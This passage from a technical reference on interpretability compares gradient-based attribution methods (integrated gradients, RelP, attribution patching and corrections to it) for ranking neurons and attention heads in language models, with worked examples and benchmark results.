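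How much integration improves a ranking depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues tested the scores on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that had moved furthest from their reference values, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In both layers they tested, the average error of conductance was within 1% of the error of gradient times change in activation. DeepLIFT's errors were 8% and 43% lower than those of conductance. Conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps, and the gradient score took 14 seconds. They warn against generalising from these results, because the gradient score fails when units saturate and they had chosen an output measure that avoids one source of saturation.

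Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used integrated gradients with ten steps as their standard method for ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier. They describe activation times gradient as prone to noisy fluctuations when computed at a single point. In every layer they studied, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

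### Relevance propagation with frozen non-linear steps

RelP, short for relevance patching, costs as much as attribution patching but changes the backward pass. The forward pass runs as usual. In the backward pass, RelP replaces each non-linear step with multiplication by a constant, which it freezes at the value from the current prompt. Arora and colleagues use these rules for Llama 3.1:

| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
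|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | divides each number by the list's root mean square | treats the root mean square as a constant |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | x·σ(x), where σ is a sigmoid | treats σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | adds up other tokens' values, multiplied by attention weights | treats the weights as constants |
| Product of two activations | a·b | halves the gradient to a and to b |

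RelP then multiplies the modified gradient by the change in activation, hᵢ − rᵢ.

Freezing helps with normalisation, which saturates by design. For example, dividing a positive number a by its own size always gives 1, so the ordinary gradient and the attribution patching score are both zero, even though setting a to zero would remove the 1. RelP instead treats the division as multiplication by a constant. If a = 2, the constant is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

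The half rule in the last row matters because feed-forward blocks in recent models multiply two signals. Each neuron computes SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where g and u are learned weights. Take x = 1, g = 2 and u = 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. With σ frozen, the activation equals 5.28·x², whose gradient at x = 1 is 10.56. Gradient times input is then twice the activation, and the score would double again at every such block during the backward pass. Halving the gradient brings the score back to 5.28, the value of the activation.

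With these rules, RelP satisfies completeness for a zero reference without integration, as long as the network adds no constants of its own. In the running example, it gives 0.5 to each unit. Completeness is not guaranteed when the references come from a contrasting prompt, because the frozen constants come only from the original prompt. If both reference activations were 0.5 instead of 0, RelP would give each unit 0.25, for a total of 0.5, but y would have changed by 0.75.

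RelP does not satisfy implementation invariance. The functions (a·b)·b and a·(b·b) are identical, but with a = b = 1 and a zero reference, the half rule gives a and b scores of 0.25 and 0.75 for the first and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives a function that is zero everywhere, yet a and b score −0.25 and 0.25, so the dummy axiom can fail too. This matters less in practice, since a researcher usually studies one network with a fixed implementation. Freezing the attention weights matters more in practice, because it gives a score of zero to any unit that acts only by changing which tokens a head attends to.

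*RelP* (2025) compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompts about who received an object. In eight language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, RelP's scores were closer than attribution patching's to the activation patching results, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward blocks.

### Agreement on linear networks

All six methods agree if everything between the units and the output measure is linear. Let

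M(h) = c + w1·h1 + … + wn·hn.

When M is linear in the activations, with weight wᵢ on unit i, patching that unit changes M by wᵢ·(hᵢ − rᵢ). The gradient is wᵢ at every point, so attribution patching gives the same score, as does averaging the gradient along any line. Conductance also gives this score, because it multiplies wᵢ by steps that add up to hᵢ − rᵢ, whatever the path's shape. RelP does too, because it has nothing to freeze or halve. The scores add up to M(h) − M(r), so even exact patching and attribution patching satisfy completeness.

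Any difference between the methods' scores therefore comes from non-linear steps after the unit. In a language model, only a final normalisation comes between the last layer's neurons and the logits, so the choice of method should matter least there and most in early layers. The next table gives the scores from the running example, where a single multiplication is enough to make the methods' scores differ.

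| Method | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conductance | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| IG-activations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| RelP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The compute requirements below are for one pair of prompts, n units, L layers and Z steps, and exclude the one or two runs that produce the stored activations. All six methods satisfy linearity.

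| Method | Passes | Completeness within a layer | Dummy axiom | Implementation invariance | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | n forward | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Attribution patching | 1 forward, 1 backward | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Conductance | Z forward, Z backward | yes | yes | yes, for a given path | no |
| IG-inputs | Z forward, Z backward | no | yes | yes, for a given path | no |
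| IG-activations | Z·L forward, Z·L backward | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RelP | 1 forward, 1 backward | zero reference only | not always | no | not always |

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested whether the choice of method and unit changes how many units a researcher needs. They used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and four sets of simple sentences in which the verb must match the subject in number. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In the harder sets, another noun or a clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms.

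For each set, they averaged the scores over 300 training pairs and took the k highest-scoring units as the circuit, the set of units that is supposed to carry out the task. They counted the same neuron at two tokens as two units. On 40 held-out pairs, they then replaced every candidate unit outside the circuit with its average activation. If m is the average logit difference,

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all units ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all units ablated).

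Circuit completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the other units intact. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. For example, the full model might have a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated model a logit difference of 0. If the logit difference is 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

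The first comparison used IG-activations throughout and changed only the units being ranked. In a feed-forward block, these can be the activations of its neurons or the dimensions of its output, which the model adds to the running list. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions that gave similar results. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because neurons have special axes and the block's output does not. The scores fit this explanation. Neuron scores were more widely spread, with more extreme values, so a few neurons made up a larger share of the total. High-scoring neurons also occurred throughout the model, whereas high-scoring output dimensions were mostly in the last two layers.

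With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder latents did. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. A five-word prompt has about 2.3 million candidates, because each of the 14,336 neurons in each of the model's 32 layers counts once per word. RelP also helped slightly with latents for the blocks' outputs, but not with latents for the running list. The latents came from Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders, in versions with eight times as many latents as the layer has dimensions.

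RelP used one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues count ten for integrated gradients. If each layer needs its own line, as Mueller and colleagues describe, integrated gradients takes ten passes per layer, and the difference in computation is even larger.

The ordering held when the researchers scored neurons without contrasting sentences, using zero as the reference. This matters because ordinary text rarely comes in matched pairs. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also avoid contrasts by looking for directions that the gradients of paraphrased prompts share. Their rankings of heads and feed-forward weights were comparable to or better than those from edge attribution patching on twelve tasks, though only in two small models.

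Neurons also had an advantage over block outputs in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but all of this evidence concerns one grammatical rule in sentences built from templates. That comparison also did not include attention heads, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

Arora and colleagues also scored connections between neurons, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. RelP reached a faithfulness above 80% with about 100,000 connections and did better than IG-inputs. It worked best when they stopped gradients from passing through the feed-forward blocks in between, so that each score measured only the direct effect of one neuron on another.

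A second case study tested whether the top neurons make sense to a human reader. The researchers asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used the sum of the five largest logits as the output measure and kept the neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state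 on most of the 50 questions. These tests confirm that the high-scoring neurons have effects that match their descriptions. They provide less evidence about the ranking as a whole, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions from those that had already passed the score threshold.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods across tasks and models, and one of its two tracks is for circuits. This track covers four kinds of task: working out who receives an object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks either nodes, meaning attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, or the edges between them. The benchmark keeps the top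 0.1% of nodes or edges, then the top 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, each time replacing the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size.

Two numbers summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve (higher is better), and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). CPR rewards units that make the right answer more likely, while CMD rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including the parts that make the right answer less likely. The table gives CMD for some of the original results.

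| Method | Receiver task, GPT-2 small | Receiver task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| IG-inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| IG-activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
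| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

IG-inputs was the best method on average. Exact patching came first for GPT-2 but did much worse than its approximations for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The method is so slow that they used fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict well what happens when many are removed together, so a more accurate score for single units doesn't guarantee a better set.

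Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Llama 3.1 tasks. RelP and attribution patching both had an average CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations. RelP's large advantage on neurons thus did not extend to ranking edges between heads and blocks, where the plain gradient was already accurate.

The benchmark's leaderboard has stayed open to new entries since the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). In September 2026, the leading entry was a learned ranking from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). Their method gives every unit an adjustable score that starts at zero. Each training step draws a random circuit size k, keeps the k highest-scoring units mostly intact, blends the others towards their reference activations, and adjusts all scores by gradient descent to preserve the original answer.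 The first step computes a version of attribution patching, and averaging that step over many draws of k gives a version of integrated gradients. Later steps account for how units work together. Training takes a lot of compute, with 5,000 steps in some of the paper's experiments, but the number of steps does not grow with the number of units.

The learned ranking had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This lead is hard to interpret because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a ranking leaves out units that work against the answer. For example, if promoting units add 3 to a logit difference and opposing units subtract 2, the full model's difference is 1, and the promoting units alone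 have a faithfulness of 3.

*Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges this flaw in CPR and also notes that half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of all units, which makes CPR a poor measure of small circuits. The paper therefore adds a measure of how often a circuit gives the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, the paper's learned ranking beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of unit. The paper also found that rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned one mainly on feed-forward blocks, and much less on attention heads.

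*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compared the released Matryoshka circuits with its own method, which also accounts for interactions between units. Over twelve combinations of task and model, the average CMD was 0.24 for the new method and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Random rankings of edges scored about 0.7 in the original benchmark, though node and edge results are not strictly comparable. The Matryoshka faithfulness curve rose earlier, so its top units restored the answer with a smaller circuit. CMD therefore favours the new method and CPR favours Matryoshka, which makes CPR a poor guide for someone who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour.

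### Eight scores for single neurons

The benchmark mostly ranks large components. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead compared eight scores for single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, all of which take little compute. The researchers used each score to pick the top five neurons in every layer at the last token of a million prompts. They grouped neurons that often appeared together, then used ablation to test whether a group was both necessary and sufficient for what at least one layer contributed to a prediction. They reported the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one group passed.

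| Score, using absolute values | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output direction | 2.74% |
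| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Groups with randomly shuffled members explained 2.91%, slightly more than groups based on any score without a gradient. Choosing neurons by activation was therefore no better than chance on this test. Using both activation and gradient mattered much more than the choice of output measure. The percentages depend on the grouping step as well as the scores. The test also slightly favours activation times gradient, because it sets neurons to zero and measures the change in the model's own prediction, which is close to what that score estimates. The comparison does not include RelP or integrated gradients.

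Shilov and colleagues also checked the best-performing score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier researchers had linked to addition. They computed scores on 256 plain addition prompts and 256 questions about weekdays, and took the layer's 40 highest-scoring neurons for each. These included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 relevant neurons for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average. The list for plain addition still left out 11 of the 28, so a list of 40 is a good place to start looking but is incomplete.

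### Matching the method to the question

For a first pass over the neurons of a language model, RelP has the best supporting evidence for the amount of compute it needs. For heads and whole blocks, plain attribution patching works about as well. The slower methods are worth using to study a few units, the total effect of a single layer, or a set of units that have to work together.

| Question | Compute budget | Suitable method |
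|---|---|---|
| Which of millions of neurons deserve a closer look? | one backward pass per prompt | RelP |
| Which heads, blocks or edges matter for a task? | one to five backward passes per pair of prompts | attribution patching, or IG-inputs if the budget allows |
| How do the units of one layer divide up its effect? | 10 to 100 backward passes per prompt for that layer | IG-activations |
| How does the effect of changing the input flow through a layer? | 10 to 100 backward passes per prompt | conductance |
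| What happens if this particular unit is replaced? | one forward pass per unit and prompt | exact patching |
| Which units would change the output most per unit of steering? | one backward pass per prompt | the gradient alone, then a test at the intended strength |
| Which set of a given size best preserves the behaviour? | thousands of training steps | a learned ranking, judged by CMD |

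## Finding and correcting wrong scores

A gradient score can overrate or underrate a unit. Overrating does little harm, because the researcher discovers it when patching the top-ranked units. An underrated unit goes unnoticed unless someone patches every unit, which the score was meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on underrated units when they examined attribution patching in 2024. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found two common causes of underrating.

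### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

At each token, an attention head computes a query and takes its dot product with the key of every token so far. A softmax turns these products into attention weights, which add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results to get its output.

Attribution patching misses many queries and keys because the softmax is nearly flat once one token has almost all the weight. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid of the query-key product, measured relative to the other tokens. Suppose this product is 5, so the weight is 0.993, and patching the key lowers the product to −5. The weight falls to 0.007, a drop of 0.987. Attribution patching multiplies the initial gradient, 0.0066, by the change of 10 in the product, so it estimates a drop of 0.066, about a fifteenth of the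 real one.

Kramár and colleagues solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from there on:

score = Σ (change in attention weight) × ∂M/∂(attention weight).

In the example, this uses the full drop of 0.987. The extra computation for all queries and keys together is less than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a unit's direct and indirect effects. A unit can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, an error of 11%, the estimated total is zero and the unit appears to have no effect.

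GradDrop corrects for cancellation by running one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has twelve layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, and the other eleven passes give 0. The combined score is 1/11, or 0.09, so the unit is no longer at the bottom of the ranking.

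In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its score must have been wrong for another reason, perhaps that several indirect effects cancelled each other.

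AtP\* combines both remedies. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt and averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. When averaging, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Redundant attention

A unit that matters only together with another unit can get a score of zero even when the gradient correctly measures its individual effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this inside the softmax. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the query-key product of either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, and the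 output stays at 1. Removing both products moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. This is the same OR gate as in the toy network, and exact patching of single units also misses it.

The gradient shows why. Let s be the attention weights and let gₖ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to weight k. The gradient with respect to the query-key product of token j is

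sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ·(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all tokens with noticeable weight contribute equally, every difference in the sum is either zero or multiplied by a tiny weight.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, evens out the attention weights during the backward pass by dividing the query-key products by 2 before the softmax. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values, this changes the weights to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07 and raises the gradient for the first token from 0.005 to 0.015. GIM freezes normalisation and halves gradients at products, as RelP does, but unlike RelP it lets gradients pass through the attention weights.

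To count how often this redundancy occurs, Edin and colleagues searched the most influential 1% of attention weights for cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for IG-inputs, but CPR can reward a circuit for exceeding the full model. On CMD, the two methods were about level.

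GIM's scores are based on the assumption that any change reaches all the redundant attention weights together, so they don't measure the effect of patching one unit. Edin and colleagues concede that this assumption may be false for some inputs and models.

### A reliability score

These remedies address known causes of error, but a researcher with a new model also needs to know whether its scores are reliable, because good results on one model are weak evidence about another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

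In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, published in June 2026, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang derive a test from the second-order term that attribution patching leaves out. Let δ be the change that patching makes to a unit's activation a. The effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term, ∇M·δ, is the attribution patching estimate. (It is the change caused by the patch, so its sign is opposite to that of a score for the unit's contribution.) H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly M curves in the direction of the patch. For a single number, it is simply M″·δ². The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size. The reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate:

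**reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|estimate|).**

Despite its name, a low value is good. A value near 1 means that curvature could cancel the whole estimate.

Suppose M(a) = 3a − a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, so δ = 1. The gradient at a = 1 is 3 − 2 = 1, so the estimated effect is 1·δ = 1. But M(1) and M(2) are both 2, so the true effect is 0. The second derivative is −2, which gives a reliability score of 2/(2·1) = 1. Adding the second-order term, ½·(−2)·1² = −1, corrects the estimate to 0. The correction is exact here because M is quadratic.

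The test also flags the saturated key from the earlier example. The estimated change in attention weight is −0.066 and the second-order term is −0.33, so the reliability score is 4.9. The corrected estimate of −0.39 is much better, but still less than half the true change of −0.987.

For large patches, the correction can make the estimate worse. If M(a) = 1/(1 + a) and the patch goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is −0.75, the estimate is −3 and the corrected value is +6. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps, correct the estimate at each step and add up the results. With five steps, the estimate in the example is −0.58. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

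Their derivation assumes that M is smooth, so the correction can fail when M has an abrupt cap. In the earlier network that caps its output at 1, the hidden unit's activation is 2, where the gradient and second derivative are both zero. The corrected estimate for setting the unit to zero is therefore still 0 instead of −1. Zhang and Wang treat the reliability score as infinite when the estimate is zero, which at least flags the unit. Using five steps again helps, giving −0.8, because the last two steps start below the cap.

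### Curvature from the rest of the network

In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The second-order term is easy to compute from the activation function alone, but corrections based on it had errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

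The rest of the network is therefore the main source of error. It includes every normalisation, softmax and multiplication between the unit and the output, so a researcher cannot tell from a unit's own formula whether its score is reliable.

The size of the error depends heavily on the kind of unit. The table gives median errors relative to the true effect in Pythia-410M.

| Unit | Attribution patching | After second-order correction |
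|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole running list of numbers for a token | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The third row covers neuron activations as defined in this reference. The gradient was already accurate for them, and the correction hardly helped. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same effect on the network, so a researcher can avoid most of the error in the second row by scoring the activation itself.

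Medians can hide large errors in the units that matter most. Zhang and Wang also measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Who receives an object, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
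| Who receives an object, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Completing facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that one step overshot, as in the example of 1/(1 + a). On facts, errors remained large regardless of the number of steps. They were also large in Gemma-2-2B, where even integrating the gradient along each head's own path in ten steps left an error of 40.6%. That method should give the exact effect with enough steps, so either ten steps were far too few or the errors on facts have some other source.

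### The cost of flagging and correcting

Zhang and Wang recommend scoring all units by attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged ones.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those were that far off. The reliability score detected bad estimates much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of units with the smallest patches, with an AUROC above 0.97 in every model tested. On GPT-2, correcting only the units with a reliability score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every unit and used 28% of the compute.

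Flagging units for the one-step correction may not save much computation, because the reliability score already requires δᵀHδ, the only new quantity in that correction. Flagging is more useful for choosing which units get a five-step correction or an exact patch.

Two backward passes are enough to compute δᵀHδ without writing out the full Hessian. The first gives the gradient, whose dot product with δ is a single number. The second differentiates that number to give the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and the dot product of δ with Hδ is δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang report that correcting all heads takes 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that integrating the gradient along every head's own path would take about 25 days on one GPU for one task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours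 per task on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

This speed depends on sharing one Hessian-vector product among all units. If δ contains the changes to all units at once, unit i's part of δᵀHδ is

δᵢ × Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·δⱼ,

which includes its interactions with every other unit. For y = h1·h2, with both activations going from 1 to 0, the attribution patching estimate of −1 for each unit is exactly right. The shared product adds 0.5 to each and makes both wrong. These interactions can be large. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng measured them for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, and the interaction terms were typically 77 times a head's own curvature.

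Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each unit avoids the interactions but is slow. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per product and 0.009 seconds per exact patch, running the patches in batches of 16. For a short list of flagged units, exact patching is therefore faster and more accurate than the second-order correction.

### Correcting the rest from a few exact measurements

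Zhang and colleagues go a step further and use exact patches to correct the units they did not patch. Their method, Guided-AP, appeared in October 2026. It relies on the fact that attribution patching often errs in the same direction for many units on the same prompt. For a layer of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons and a budget of 256 exact patches, it works as follows:

1. Score all neurons by attribution patching and sort them into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates.
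2. Draw eight neurons at random from each group, patch these 64 exactly and subtract each estimate from the true effect to get its error.
3. Add the median of the 64 errors to the estimate of every neuron that has no exact measurement.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates and use their exact effects.

The median works better than the mean here because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03, which is close to most of them, while the mean is 0.12. Random sampling also matters. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the average error on two of the three tasks was 80 to 93% higher than with no shift.

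With 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP's average error was 17 to 26% lower than that of a simpler method with the same running time, which runs exact patches for the largest estimates and leaves the others unchanged. The next table shows the total error over all neurons as a share of the total effect, from a smaller comparison with 30 prompts per task.

| Task | Attribution patching | Exact patches for the largest estimates | Guided-AP |
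|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object | 1.47% | 1.29% | 0.95% |
| Completing facts | 1.83% | 1.73% | 1.23% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.40% | 0.91% | 0.72% |

Guided-AP took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds per layer, compared with 0.3 seconds for attribution patching. In the same comparison, second-order corrections for 256 neurons took almost 19 seconds and left larger errors than Guided-AP on all three tasks. Guided-AP also reduced the average error in Qwen3-32B by 14 to 18%.

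A second version corrects the estimate of a unit's average effect over many prompts. It relies on the same unit often having a similar error each time. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts per task. They averaged each head's errors and added the result to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On facts, this cut the error of the averages by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Qwen3-8B, although the measurements covered only 13 to 18% of the heads. Averaging the measured effects alone, without attribution patching, gave errors 6 to 15 times as large.

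The correction can also increase a head's error. It lowers the error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves one of 0.15. On the task of identifying who receives an object, the correction raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Even where the correction helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the measurements had used.

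### Lower error and better rankings

Scores with smaller errors can still rank units worse. Suppose two units have true effects of 1.0 and 0.9. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.45 are far too low but rank the units correctly, while estimates of 0.94 and 0.96 are much closer to the true effects but reverse the order. The order is guaranteed to be correct only when the gap between the two true effects is larger than the two errors combined.

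The single-prompt version of Guided-AP could not have improved the ranking much. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so their order stays the same when they are sorted from most positive to most negative. Sorting by absolute value can change the order slightly. For example, a shift of 0.03 turns estimates of 0.10 and −0.11 into 0.13 and −0.08, which swaps their order. Guided-AP and the simpler method both had nearly perfect recall of the ten largest effects (the share of them that appear in the method's own top ten). This is unsurprising because both methods measure exactly the effects of the neurons with the largest estimates.

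Zhang and colleagues did not establish a gain in recall for average effects either, even though the error on facts was much lower. One variant learns from curvature instead of exact patches and uses the result to choose which heads to patch. In one test on Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

The second-order correction also left the overall ranking almost unchanged. Zhang and Wang compared each ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of units is in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correction changed τ from 0.568 to 0.567 on one GPT-2 task and from 0.719 to 0.734 for facts in Gemma-2-2B.

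A small change in the overall ranking can matter near the cut-off for a short list. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small helps to detect repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on the task of identifying who receives an object. Its true effect is 0.77, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th, so a top-20 list would have left it out. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged it, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. On this task, the correction raised the share of the true top ten found from 80% to 90%. On a task about comparing years, the five-step version raised the share of the true top five found from 70% to 83%.

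For a short list, the evidence favours exact patching of the highest-ranked units, with reliability scores used to find candidates lower down. Guided-AP is more useful when effect sizes matter, for example when comparing the total effects of two layers.

None of this rules out an important unit that every score has missed. Kramár and colleagues check for such units without using gradients. They set aside the top-ranked units (1,024 in their tests) and patch random sets of the others. For each remaining unit, they subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it. If effects roughly add up, this difference estimates the unit's own effect, and every run helps estimate the effects of all the remaining units at once. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, for instance at 99% confidence, on the largest effect among the remaining units. Interactions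 between units can bias the estimates, and the bias grows with the size of the random sets.

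## Choosing the units to rank

Even an exact score depends on what the researcher counts as a unit. A layer's activations form a vector, and the researcher can describe it using one axis per neuron or any rotated set of axes. Each set gives a different list of units to score.

### One activation vector, three rankings

Suppose a layer has the activations h = (3, 1), the reference is zero and the output measure is M = h1 + 2·h2, which equals 5. The score of a direction e of length 1 is the activation along e times the gradient along e:

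S(e) = (h·e) × (∇M·e).

The table gives the scores for three pairs of axes at right angles.

| Axes | Activations | Gradients | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 and 2.6 | −0.4 and 2.2 | −0.72 and 5.72 |
| (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 and 0 | 1.58 and 1.58 | 5 and 0 |

The scores add up to 5 in every row. M is linear, so exact patching, integrated gradients and the other methods all give the same scores. But turning the axes by 37 degrees, from the first row to the second, moves the first axis from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

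In the third row, the first axis points along the activation vector and gets the whole score, as consistency under a change of coordinates requires. A reply in the comments on the Apollo Research post explains that on a single example, the relevant direction is always that of the activation vector. Choosing units this way would therefore give every prompt its own unit, but to understand how a network generalises, a researcher needs a small set of directions that the network reuses on many inputs.

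### When a layer has its own axes

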